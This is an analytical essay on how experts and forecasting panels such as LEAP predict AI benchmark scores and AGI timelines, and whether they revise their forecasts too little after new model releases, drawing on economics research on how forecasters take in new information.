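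The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. A date comparable with the older surveys has to account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% in the forecasts that assume it does (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which falls around 2057.

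LEAP's date is ten years later than the 2023 date from AI Impacts, even though AI improved greatly between the two surveys. The surveys defined the milestone differently and asked different groups of people, so the later date doesn't show that doubt about AI has grown. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to reach, but most of a panel must also agree that AI has reached it. LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers, while AI Impacts surveyed only people who publish AI research.

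## How forecasts move when a new model appears

LEAP asked about AI's impact on society twice, nine months apart. In between, Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, among many other models. The average forecast rose, but the rise had so many possible causes that we can't tell which model, if any, changed forecasters' minds.

A cleaner test would randomly split the panel into two halves. The first half would answer a question a few days before a release and again a few days after, while the second half would answer it only after. Suppose the first half forecasts a score of 30% before the release and 40% after. If the second half also forecasts 40%, the release probably caused the rise, provided nothing else important happened that week. If the second half forecasts 50%, the first half's earlier answers probably kept it from raising its forecast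 further.

LEAP can rarely run such a test. Companies seldom announce release dates far ahead, and each monthly wave has a new theme, so a model that excels at mathematics may come out while members are answering questions about robots. Even if LEAP repeated a benchmark question every month, companies might release several models between one answer and the next.

### FrontierMath forecasts before and after o3

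The closest thing to this test was an accidental one, in a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. About three weeks after it opened, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and the FrontierMath record jumped from 2% to about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) points out that the new record was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast made before the announcement.

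Epoch AI puts the earlier median about 30 points below the final score of 40.7%, and the median after the announcement about 10 points above it. That makes them roughly 11% and 51%:

| Respondents | Record at the time | Median forecast | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | About 11% | +30 | +1.7 |
| After o3 | 24% | About 51% | −10 | −0.4 |
| All | | 40% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

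The overall median was almost perfect because it fell between the forecasts of one group that was far too low and another that was somewhat too high. If OpenAI had not announced o3 until February, the same survey would probably have had a median near 11%, and people would now cite it as a severe underestimate.

Whether respondents overreacted to o3 depends partly on the scale. The median forecast rose more than the record in percentage points (40 against 22) but less in log-odds (2.1 against 2.7). The early group had expected the record to gain 1.8 in log-odds over the year, and o3 raised it by one and a half times that much within weeks. The later group expected a further gain of 1.2, which seems a moderate response to such a surprise.

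Epoch AI nevertheless describes the later forecasts as a slight overreaction, because they turned out too high. Some of the excess may come from the 24% figure, which was based on OpenAI's own tests. The highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was 18.7%. If the later group had started from 18.7% and expected the same gain in log-odds, its median would have been about 43%, only two points too high. Epoch AI's analyst also made a forecast that was too high, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

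Of the 353 respondents who answered the FrontierMath question with a single number, 132 also gave a usable range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 76.5% of those ranges did contain it. That is surprisingly close to 80% if many of the ranges date from before o3. Either the early respondents had allowed for a large surprise, or most of the ranges came from people who answered later.

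A prediction market on the same question also had a problem. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* let traders bet on ranges of scores, and the highest range was 30 to 100%. That range may have seemed adequate when the record was 2%. Traders eventually gave it an 89% chance, which didn't show whether they expected a score of 35% or 95%, and Manifold directed them to a new market with better ranges.

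### Benchmarks without a new record

The survey's other percentage benchmarks cover programming (SWE-bench Verified), simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) and hacking contests (Cybench). o3 came with a published score on the first of these but not on the other two:

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | o3's announced score | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
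| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| Cybench | 35% | None | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.03 |

Forecasts were about right or too high on benchmarks where o3 had a new score, and too low where it had none. Perhaps people readily revise their forecasts for the benchmark in the news but revise the others too little. A model that is suddenly much better at mathematics and programming is probably better at hacking too. OpenAI's later results on its own set of professional hacking contests support this, with o3 scoring 58% and its predecessor o1 scoring 23%.

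Four benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, though, and the Cybench miss has other causes. The survey gave the record as 35%, because Binksmith and colleagues didn't yet know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain in log-odds, their median would have been 71%, which would have removed almost half of the error. Some respondents also thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

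At least some of the optimism spread to other benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The record score rose only from 0.60 to 0.61 during the survey, but people who answered after the o3 announcement generally gave higher forecasts. The median of all forecasts was 1.1, and the result was 1.13 on the five problems that testers used.

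### Early and late respondents were different people

AI Digest compared earlier respondents with later ones, who were different people. It advertised the survey on X, through its mailing list and through its staff's networks. Well-known AI researchers also shared their forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers. The later group may therefore simply have contained more people who expected rapid AI progress. The effect on the comparison could be large, because respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 gave noticeably higher FrontierMath forecasts than the rest.

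But self-selection can't explain the whole rise. The best score to date can't fall, so any late respondent who accepted OpenAI's figure had to forecast at least 24%. That minimum accounts for about 13 of the 40 points between the two medians. The other 27 could come from revised forecasts, different respondents or a change in the survey. Partway through, the organizers updated the scores they showed respondents, so some late respondents may have reacted to the new score without knowing anything else about o3.

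The survey's background questions allow a partial check for self-selection. A large difference in AI experience between early and late respondents would point to it. Their expectations about when machines will outdo people are much less useful here, because o3 may have changed those too. Adjusting for them would then remove part of the effect the comparison is supposed to measure.

A new edition of the survey opened in January 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). People who took both editions could form a small panel. But the editions are a year apart, so it would be hard, as with LEAP, to separate the effect of one model release from another's.

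### News that arrived during LEAP's surveys

Two important announcements came during or close to LEAP's first wave, which ran from June to August 2025. In July, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which raised the FrontierMath record from 19% to 29%. The median expert forecast 31% for the end of the year, but this figure may combine answers given before and after GPT-5's release. A member who answered 31% in June was predicting a gain of 12 points, while one who had seen GPT-5's score was predicting a gain of only two.

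How much the olympiad results should have changed forecasts is debatable. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that they revealed little about progress because, by bad luck, the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, gives reasons for a larger revision. The model had written proofs several pages long, which are hard to check automatically, and OpenAI credited general-purpose training methods instead of techniques built for the olympiad. Writing long proofs matters more for the Millennium Prize Problems, which require proofs, than for FrontierMath, where the answers are mostly numbers.

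LEAP asked about the Millennium problems in its second wave, which opened on 18 August, after both announcements. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many members with high forecasts cited the olympiad medals, while members with low forecasts tended to call the olympiad a different kind of challenge. One expert instead cited a June statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious. These explanations don't establish that the medals raised anyone's forecast, because members may have cited them to support what they already believed. If Epoch AI is right that the medals revealed little, members who ignored them did not underreact.

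Wave 8 was better suited to comparing forecasts before and after a new result. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, so members had 18 days to answer before it came out and about four days after. But the Forecasting Research Institute gives only one median per group for the whole period, and it does not appear to have published answers by date for any of these waves.

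Splitting the Wave 8 answers by date would be more informative than AI Digest's comparison, because LEAP surveys the same people whatever is in the news. Members who answer late may still differ from those who answer early, but the Institute could use their forecasts from earlier waves to check whether the late group was already more optimistic.

There would probably be enough late answers to detect a sizable change. If 260 experts and superforecasters had answered at an even rate, about 47 would have answered in the last four days. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, a figure chosen only for illustration, comparing the medians of the earlier and late answers could detect a difference of about a third of a doubling, such as a rise from 3.4 to 4.3 hours. An unchanged median would be harder to interpret, because some late respondents may not have heard about METR's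 result.

### Two forecasters who explain their revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, aims to update its forecasts every quarter. According to its list of posts, it published updates on 31 December 2025, 2 April 2026 and 16 August 2026, so the second gap was four and a half months. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland make the forecasts, and Brendan Halstead added a first set in August. They mainly forecast when milestones such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, rather than benchmark scores. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

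AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces their median dates for AGI back to 2018, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds the April revision. These are some of the changes for which they gave reasons:

| Date of change | Forecaster | Median date for AGI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2060 to 2050 | Faster progress than expected on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
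| December 2024 | Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from the group's own calculations, and high RE-Bench scores |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | An argument developed by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the calculations, and evidence that AI slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Results from a new version of the calculations |
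| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | New METR results, faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |

o3 moved the median FrontierMath forecast in AI Digest's survey by about 40 points, but Kokotajlo's date for AGI was still 2027 in January 2025, and he changed it to 2028 in February. These reactions are compatible because a forecast for a benchmark's next score depends directly on its latest one, while a forecast for AGI also depends on what the forecaster thinks the benchmark leaves out.

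The April revision shows that one model's influence can be hard to isolate even when forecasters explain their changes. Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. METR had enlarged its task set and published results for several new models, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4.

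Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Roughly a third of the year-and-a-half shift may therefore come from his impression of one model. The share would be smaller if the doubling time shortens as AI improves, which the group thinks likely.

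In August the forecasts moved slightly earlier again, but the AI Futures Project changed its methods at the same time. It added two ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. It also specified that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, which some of the forecasters had already been assuming. For any forecaster who had allowed for a government slowdown, the new assumption would make the forecast date earlier even if their views had not changed.

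Unlike LEAP's published medians, this record shows each person's successive forecasts, often with a reason. But it covers only two colleagues who share data, calculations and arguments, so it can't represent experts in general. Parts of it are also reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is a guess based on a statement that human-level AI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and Lifland no longer remembers exactly why two large revisions in 2024 happened.

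Other forecasters revisit their predictions when something surprises them. Cotra, whose January 2026 forecast of time horizons looked too low by March, reviewed ten other predictions that summer after a run of AI proofs in mathematics. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Cotra writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that this prediction had seemed clearly wrong but proved more ambiguous on inspection. Reviews prompted by surprises are useful, but they leave out quiet months, when a forecaster might have lowered a forecast because nothing happened.

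### Daily and weekly forecasts

Metaculus lets people change their forecasts on any day and keeps a dated history, so in principle forecasts can be compared before and after every release. Its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had 22 forecasters and a last estimate of 42.4%, less than two percentage points above the result. This accuracy is not comparable with AI Digest's, because people on Metaculus could use news from almost the whole year. With only 22 volunteers, the median may also stay unchanged after a release because nobody visited the page that week.

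The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard of other forecasts, which the institute updates weekly without human forecasters. Several leading AI models estimate the chances of catastrophes, including ones caused by AI, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. AIRO does not forecast benchmark scores, but its questions about catastrophes are similar to ones that LEAP members answered in Wave 9.

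AI forecasters make some experiments much easier. Researchers can ask a model the same question ten times in an hour to measure how much its answers vary by chance. They could also give one copy of a model the news from before a release and a fresh copy the news from after it. The second copy would have no memory of the first answer, so it could not be influenced by it. That would be close to the ideal test, though it would show how an AI model revises its forecasts, and experts may revise theirs differently.

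AIRO's weekly changes are harder to interpret than the results of such an experiment, since a probability may change when a search returns different articles. A new model's release can also be news that affects the forecasts, and the Institute may add that same model to the group of forecasters. The average may then change because the new model reasons differently, even if the risk is the same. Running the old and new groups side by side for a few weeks would separate these effects, much as comparing matched respondents does in a human panel.

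The Institute justifies using AI forecasters partly by their results on ForecastBench. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a typical ForecastBench question is whether the Philippines will have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. Researchers can score hundreds of forecasts like that within months. Catastrophes are so rare that researchers may never be able to check AIRO's forecasts in the same way, and skill at forecasting riots is weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

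## Whether answering repeatedly corrects the error

On all four benchmarks in LEAP's first ten waves, the median expert probably expected too little progress. People who answer every month have chances to correct such an error that people who answer only once don't have. They can see how their earlier forecasts turned out, and they practice turning hunches into numbers. If they read other people's explanations, they may also find arguments they had missed.

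*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier attempts to improve people's forecasts. Repeated feedback made probability judgments more accurate in several experiments, while just telling people about common biases helped least. Chang and colleagues think feedback is necessary but probably not enough without practice.

Forecasters of AI benchmarks get feedback slowly. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title in the geopolitical tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, where the median question was open for 81 days, according to *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020). LEAP's members forecast FrontierMath in the summer of 2025, got their first result at the new year, and must wait until the end of 2027 for the second. They will learn little more from the benchmark by then, since the record is already 94%.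 Members will have to apply whatever they learn to a newer test, at a different point on its S-curve.

People also tend to start from their last answer and adjust it too little. In spring 2026, when the record score was 50% and rising fast, someone who had earlier forecast 55% for the end of 2027 might have thought 65% was a bold revision.

### A test for revising too little

Underreaction means revising a forecast in the right direction but not far enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a test for it that needs only successive forecasts and the outcome. If forecasters have made full use of the evidence, the size of their last revision says nothing about the error that remains. If they revise too little, outcomes will tend to be higher still after an upward revision and lower still after a downward one. The test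 is a regression:

outcome − new forecast = c + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + chance

The slope β shows how much weight forecasters gave to new evidence. Here G is that weight, F₀ is the old forecast, F₁ is the new forecast, and E is the forecast that the new evidence fully justifies.

1. The new forecast is a mixture of the evidence and the old forecast: F₁ = G × E + (1 − G) × F₀.
2. The revision is therefore F₁ − F₀ = G × (E − F₀).
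3. The distance still to go is E − F₁ = (1 − G) × (E − F₀).
4. Dividing the third line by the second gives (1 − G)/G.

The outcome differs from E only by luck, which averages out over many forecasts, so β = (1 − G)/G. For example, if the old forecast was 30%, the evidence justifies 60% and G is one half, the new forecast is 45%. The revision is 15 points, the remaining error is also 15 points, and the slope is 1. Other weights give other slopes:

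| Weight on new evidence (G) | New forecast | Revision | Remaining error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | +15 | +15 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 54% | +24 | +6 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 60% | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 66% | +36 | −6 | −0.17 |

A positive slope is a sign of underreaction, and a negative one of overreaction.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to the average inflation forecast of professional US forecasters from 1969 to 2010. The slope was 1.23, which makes G about 0.45. Two kinds of behavior would produce the same average. Every forecaster may have given new evidence a little less than half the weight it deserved, or 45% of them may have caught up completely each quarter while the rest did nothing. In the second case, the typical forecaster took in new information every six to seven months.

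A third possibility is that forecasters had better estimates but smoothed the numbers they published, because clients dislike forecasts that keep changing. LEAP's members have less reason to do this, since they have no clients and can win prizes for accuracy.

Underreaction seems to shrink when the news is hard to miss. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little sign of it in professional forecasts after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in the US or elsewhere. The jump in FrontierMath forecasts after o3 fits this pattern. A panel may therefore respond well to a famous release but underreact to a year of small gains that add up to as much.

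### What the test would need from LEAP

To run this test on LEAP, researchers would need two forecasts of the same benchmark for the same date, from the same people, and then the final score. LEAP had collected no such pair by July 2026, as far as its published results show. One pair would not be enough. If 250 members revised a forecast for FrontierMath, all their revisions would be judged against the same outcome, and an unexpected breakthrough would make every member seem slow to update. Even with four decades of quarterly forecasts, the estimate for inflation was compatible with any weight from about 0.3 to 0.8.

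The test also distinguishes constant bias from slowness to react. A panel whose forecasts are always ten points too low, however much it has just revised them, has an intercept c of 10 and a slope of zero. On AI benchmarks the two faults will be hard to tell apart as long as nearly every revision is upward. If five revisions of about 15 points are each followed by an error of about 15 points, a constant bias explains them as well as a G of one half does. Quiet periods would help, because a panel with a constant bias would still be 15 points too low after a month in which nothing happened and nobody revised.

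Saturation can also hide underreaction. If a panel raises its forecast from 60% to 90% and the score turns out to be 97%, the revision is 30 points and the remaining error is 7, so the implied G is 0.81. In log-odds, the revision is 1.79 and the error is 1.28, so G is only 0.58. The test should therefore use log-odds for percentage scores and doublings for time horizons.

### How individuals can overreact while the group underreacts

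A panel's average forecast can move too slowly even when each forecaster updates reasonably. For example, two forecasters might both start at 30% on a benchmark that will end at 60%. One hears evidence that points to 80%, and the other hears evidence that points to 40%. Each knows that such evidence is unreliable and gives it half weight, so they move to 55% and 35%. Neither has made a mistake, since neither could tell whether their own evidence was too high or too low. But their average forecast is 45%, although their combined evidence points to 60%.

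Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the test on both averages and individuals, using 22 series of forecasts from two surveys of professional forecasters. For the average forecast, the slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series. For individual forecasts it was negative in 14, so the typical forecaster revised too much. These are some of the slopes:

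| Forecast of | Average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Growth in nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year US government bond rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

Their explanation is that each forecaster overreacts to the news they notice, by about 50% on average, but doesn't react to news that only others have noticed. But for unemployment and short-term interest rates, individuals underreacted as well.

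Random noise in people's answers can produce false signs of individual overreaction. If someone's real forecast is 45% both times but they carelessly type 50% the second time, the typo creates an upward revision of 5 points and makes their forecast 5 points higher relative to the outcome. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against this by comparing revisions for one date with errors for another, and still found overreaction. LEAP would need a similar check, because noise could explain much of the individual movement on its one repeated question.

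Economists still disagree about how individuals respond to new information. Fuhrer examined individual answers to three surveys, including one that Bordalo and colleagues used, and found that people significantly underreact and stay too close to familiar reference points.

The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. If members each underreact to news, they need to make larger revisions, but if they overreact to the news they each see, they need to learn what the others know, and urging larger revisions would make their forecasts worse. Benchmark scores are public, and LEAP usually shows members the latest record, so information that only some members have should matter less than it does in forecasts of the economy. If LEAP's median moves too slowly on benchmarks, individual underreaction would therefore be a more likely cause than it is for inflation.

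### Practice, training and small steps

The best experimental evidence that forecasters can improve comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won IARPA's tournament. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in techniques such as starting from how often similar events have happened before. Chang and colleagues found that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the others' over four years of tournaments.

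Practice was also associated with better scores, whether or not people had been trained. The evidence that practice improved forecasts is much weaker than the evidence for training, which was assigned at random. Volunteers chose how many questions to answer, and those who chose to practice more may have been better or keener to begin with.

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 volunteers who could change their forecasts on 481 questions whenever they liked, and found that the most accurate made frequent, small changes. The average volunteer gave two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time. People who had already become superforecasters gave about five and changed the probability by 11 points, though they worked in teams, which may have helped.

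Changing forecasts often and changing them by small amounts seem to work differently. Volunteers who changed their forecasts often were no more accurate than others on their first forecast, but much more accurate on their last. They read more of the news and used it. Those who made small changes were already more accurate at the start, so they had less to correct. Neither result shows that frequent forecasters became better at the next question. LEAP's members would need to improve in that way if a benchmark saturates before they are asked about it again.

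Deliberately keeping each change small is also a poor rule. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the volunteers' forecasts with every change made larger or smaller. About 65% of the volunteers would have had better final forecasts with larger changes, and 25% with smaller ones. The median volunteer would have done best by making each change 10% larger. On average, though, changes 20 to 30% larger would have improved the Brier score by only 0.3%, so these forecasters underreacted very slightly.

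Findings from geopolitical forecasting may not hold for AI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where sudden large shifts are common, and give the example of clinical drug trials, where results arrive rarely but reveal a lot. Benchmarks are more like drug trials than geopolitics. When OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath's problems, up from a previous record of about 2%, a cautious update of 11 points would have left many forecasts below the announced score.

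### What a year of surveys did to inflation forecasts

People can also learn from taking a survey without receiving training or scores. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks about 1,300 Americans each month what inflation they expect, and each person can take part for up to 12 months. *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* (Kim and Binder, 2023) measured how the same person's answers changed from one survey to the next, after allowing for changes in the economy.

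By the second survey, people's forecasts of inflation over the next year had fallen by 1.2 percentage points. By the twelfth, they had fallen by 2.6 points, and people's stated uncertainty was 34% lower. Because American households usually expect too much inflation, the lower forecasts were more accurate. The average error was 2 points smaller in the second survey than in the first, and 4.3 points smaller in the twelfth.

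Dropouts don't explain the change, because Kim and Binder's main analysis covers only people who completed all 12 surveys, and the results were similar for people who left early. The most likely explanation is that being asked about inflation makes people pay attention to it. People who already knew more about inflation, such as retirees and those with more education, changed less, and people's forecasts of their own earnings hardly changed.

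Kim and Binder can't rule out the alternative explanation that people merely get better at expressing what they already believed. This seems less likely to explain the whole effect, because the effect depends on what is happening in the economy. In another survey, which interviews people twice, the second answers are usually lower than newcomers' answers, but in 2021, when inflation was climbing, they were higher. Repetition seems to have moved people towards the facts, whether that meant answering higher or lower.

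The time between surveys also matters. In that second survey, interviews are six months apart and the average effect is only 0.3 points. Business executives, who answer quarterly and start out better informed, also change by only 0.2 to 0.3 points in their first six months.

LEAP's experts resemble the executives more than the households. They know the subject before they join, and each wave brings mostly new questions, so they should learn little from answering. Members of the public should have more to learn, yet on LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact on society, the public's forecast changed the least. This is some evidence against the idea that answering surveys alone raised the forecasts, though respondents can't look up AI's impact in 2040 as they can last month's inflation.

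### Why a control group of newcomers is needed

If LEAP asks about FrontierMath again and the errors are smaller, repetition may not be the reason. A forecast made six months before a deadline should be more accurate than one made two years before it, because there is less time for surprises and a more recent score to start from.

Newcomers who answer on the same day have those advantages too, but no experience on the panel. Suppose the panel's median error falls from 30 points to 5. If the newcomers' median error is also 5, experience made no visible difference, but if it is 12, experience may have reduced the error by about 7 points. The organizers would have to recruit both groups in the same way, and even then the difference could partly reflect which panelists chose to stay.

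If the organizers compare veterans with newcomers only once, the result can mislead them, because the difference between the two groups changes over time. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, newcomers to the New York survey expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while people who had answered before expected 2.4%. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, newcomers' forecasts responded about 50% more strongly to gasoline prices than those of the most experienced participants. An experienced panel's forecasts can therefore stay steady while other people's are changing.

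*What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) argues that people stop being representative after their first survey, so their later answers should not be used. Kim and Binder would keep the panel, but recruit more newcomers and invite only some of them back. Discarding later answers makes sense for measuring what the general public believes, but it goes too far for a panel like LEAP, whose accuracy is worth knowing even if its members have become unusually well informed.

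### From the 2022 tournament to LEAP

Without such an experiment, the nearest thing to a long record is a comparison of separate forecasting projects. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, four of them about AI performance. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

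| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little of AI, and superforecasters were further off. Four related questions can't show how often this happens. But both groups expected too much of green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both technologies, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate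 on hydrogen. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field as well as knowledge of it.

Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' views of AI risk, even though the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments. Combining forecasts worked much better. The groups' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, but they didn't beat a simple extrapolation of past trends.

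LEAP's experts don't look clearly better calibrated than the tournament's. Their median forecast put the chance of a FrontierMath score as high as the one at the end of 2025 at a little over 25%, about the same as the probabilities the tournament's experts gave to the MATH and MMLU results. LEAP's experts were also forecasting only about half a year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to forecast years ahead.

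The superforecasters changed more. In 2022 they gave the AI results less than half the probability that experts did. By the summer of 2025 they forecast about the same FrontierMath scores as LEAP's experts. Their 2026 forecasts for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks and when it would beat superforecasters were both two years earlier than the experts'. They appear to have learned from a serious mistake, but the change could also reflect different questions and a different set of superforecasters. Even if they did learn, they corrected only part of the error, because their 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon was almost as low as the experts'.

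Forecasts from successive projects erred in the same direction from 2022 to 2026, but they can't show whether the errors are shrinking. The projects used different benchmarks, at different points on the S-curve, and forecast between half a year and several years ahead.

### One panelist's corrections

Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, publicly reviewed those forecasts in October 2026 and attributed the errors in the early ones to two mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older trend, and Todd often forecast something halfway between. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20%.

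Experience should be able to correct both mistakes, and Todd reports correcting them by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. LEAP's results can't have led to the correction, because its first benchmark date was the end of that year. Todd must have learned from following the scores as they came out, which anyone could do without joining a panel.

The forecasts themselves only partly support the claim of improvement:

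- On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% in August 2025. The review gives the date as the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 1 January 2026, so this was probably a forecast for the end of 2025. If so, it was about 9 points too low, almost the same as the median expert's.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 dates from late 2025, when the corrections should have been nearly complete, and the actual score passed it almost immediately.
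- On METR's 80% time horizon, Todd's spring 2026 forecast of 6 hours was well above the median expert's and seems to be on track.

The improvement therefore depends largely on one forecast that hasn't resolved yet. That forecast is still encouraging, because Todd drew a better conclusion than the other members from the same public data.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was 97%, which may turn out to be almost exactly right. Todd still counts it as too slow, because the record had reached 94% more than three years before that date. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a forecast near that limit can be close to the final score even if progress came years sooner than expected. A forecaster who saw only LEAP's official results would not learn of the timing error.

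The review also describes a mistake that better trend lines wouldn't have fixed, because extrapolating a benchmark can't show what the benchmark leaves out. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that solving problems with known answers is much easier than having new ideas.

This is one person's account, written after the results were known, and Todd writes about AI for a living. A typical member with 44 minutes a month to spare may have learned less.

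### Work, revenue and the wider economy

If members underestimate only benchmark scores, the cause might be something specific to benchmarks, such as AI companies training their models to do well on them. LEAP's forecasts about how people use AI and what they pay for it help check this. These results come from Todd, who reports only some of the questions.

Members again forecast too low on the share of American working hours that involve generative AI, but this is better evidence of a bad starting figure than of doubts about AI. Their typical forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, and the result was 5.7%. The survey had shown them a starting figure of 2%, which Murphy and colleagues later corrected to about 4.1%. Members expected the share to double, but by the corrected figures it rose by only about 40%. If they had started from 4.1%, expecting it to double would have made their forecast 2.5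 points too high, and adding the same two points would have made it 0.4 points too high.

The revenue forecasts are stronger evidence that the error extends beyond benchmarks. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion a year by July. Revenue has no ceiling or faulty answer key, and training a model on test questions can't raise it directly. But it depends on prices and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, as well as on the models' ability.

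Forecasters who have learned to expect faster progress may now forecast too much of it. Todd's median for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion a year. If that covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to grow by about 18% a month from July to reach it. Todd's range also includes lower figures.

The scenario *AI 2027* shows that the same forecasters can be too optimistic about some things and too cautious about others. Events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described, but it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

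Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on overall economic growth or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. This forecast was easier to get right because total output and employment usually change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that predicted no change. A panel can therefore be right about growth and employment for years without understanding how fast AI is improving.
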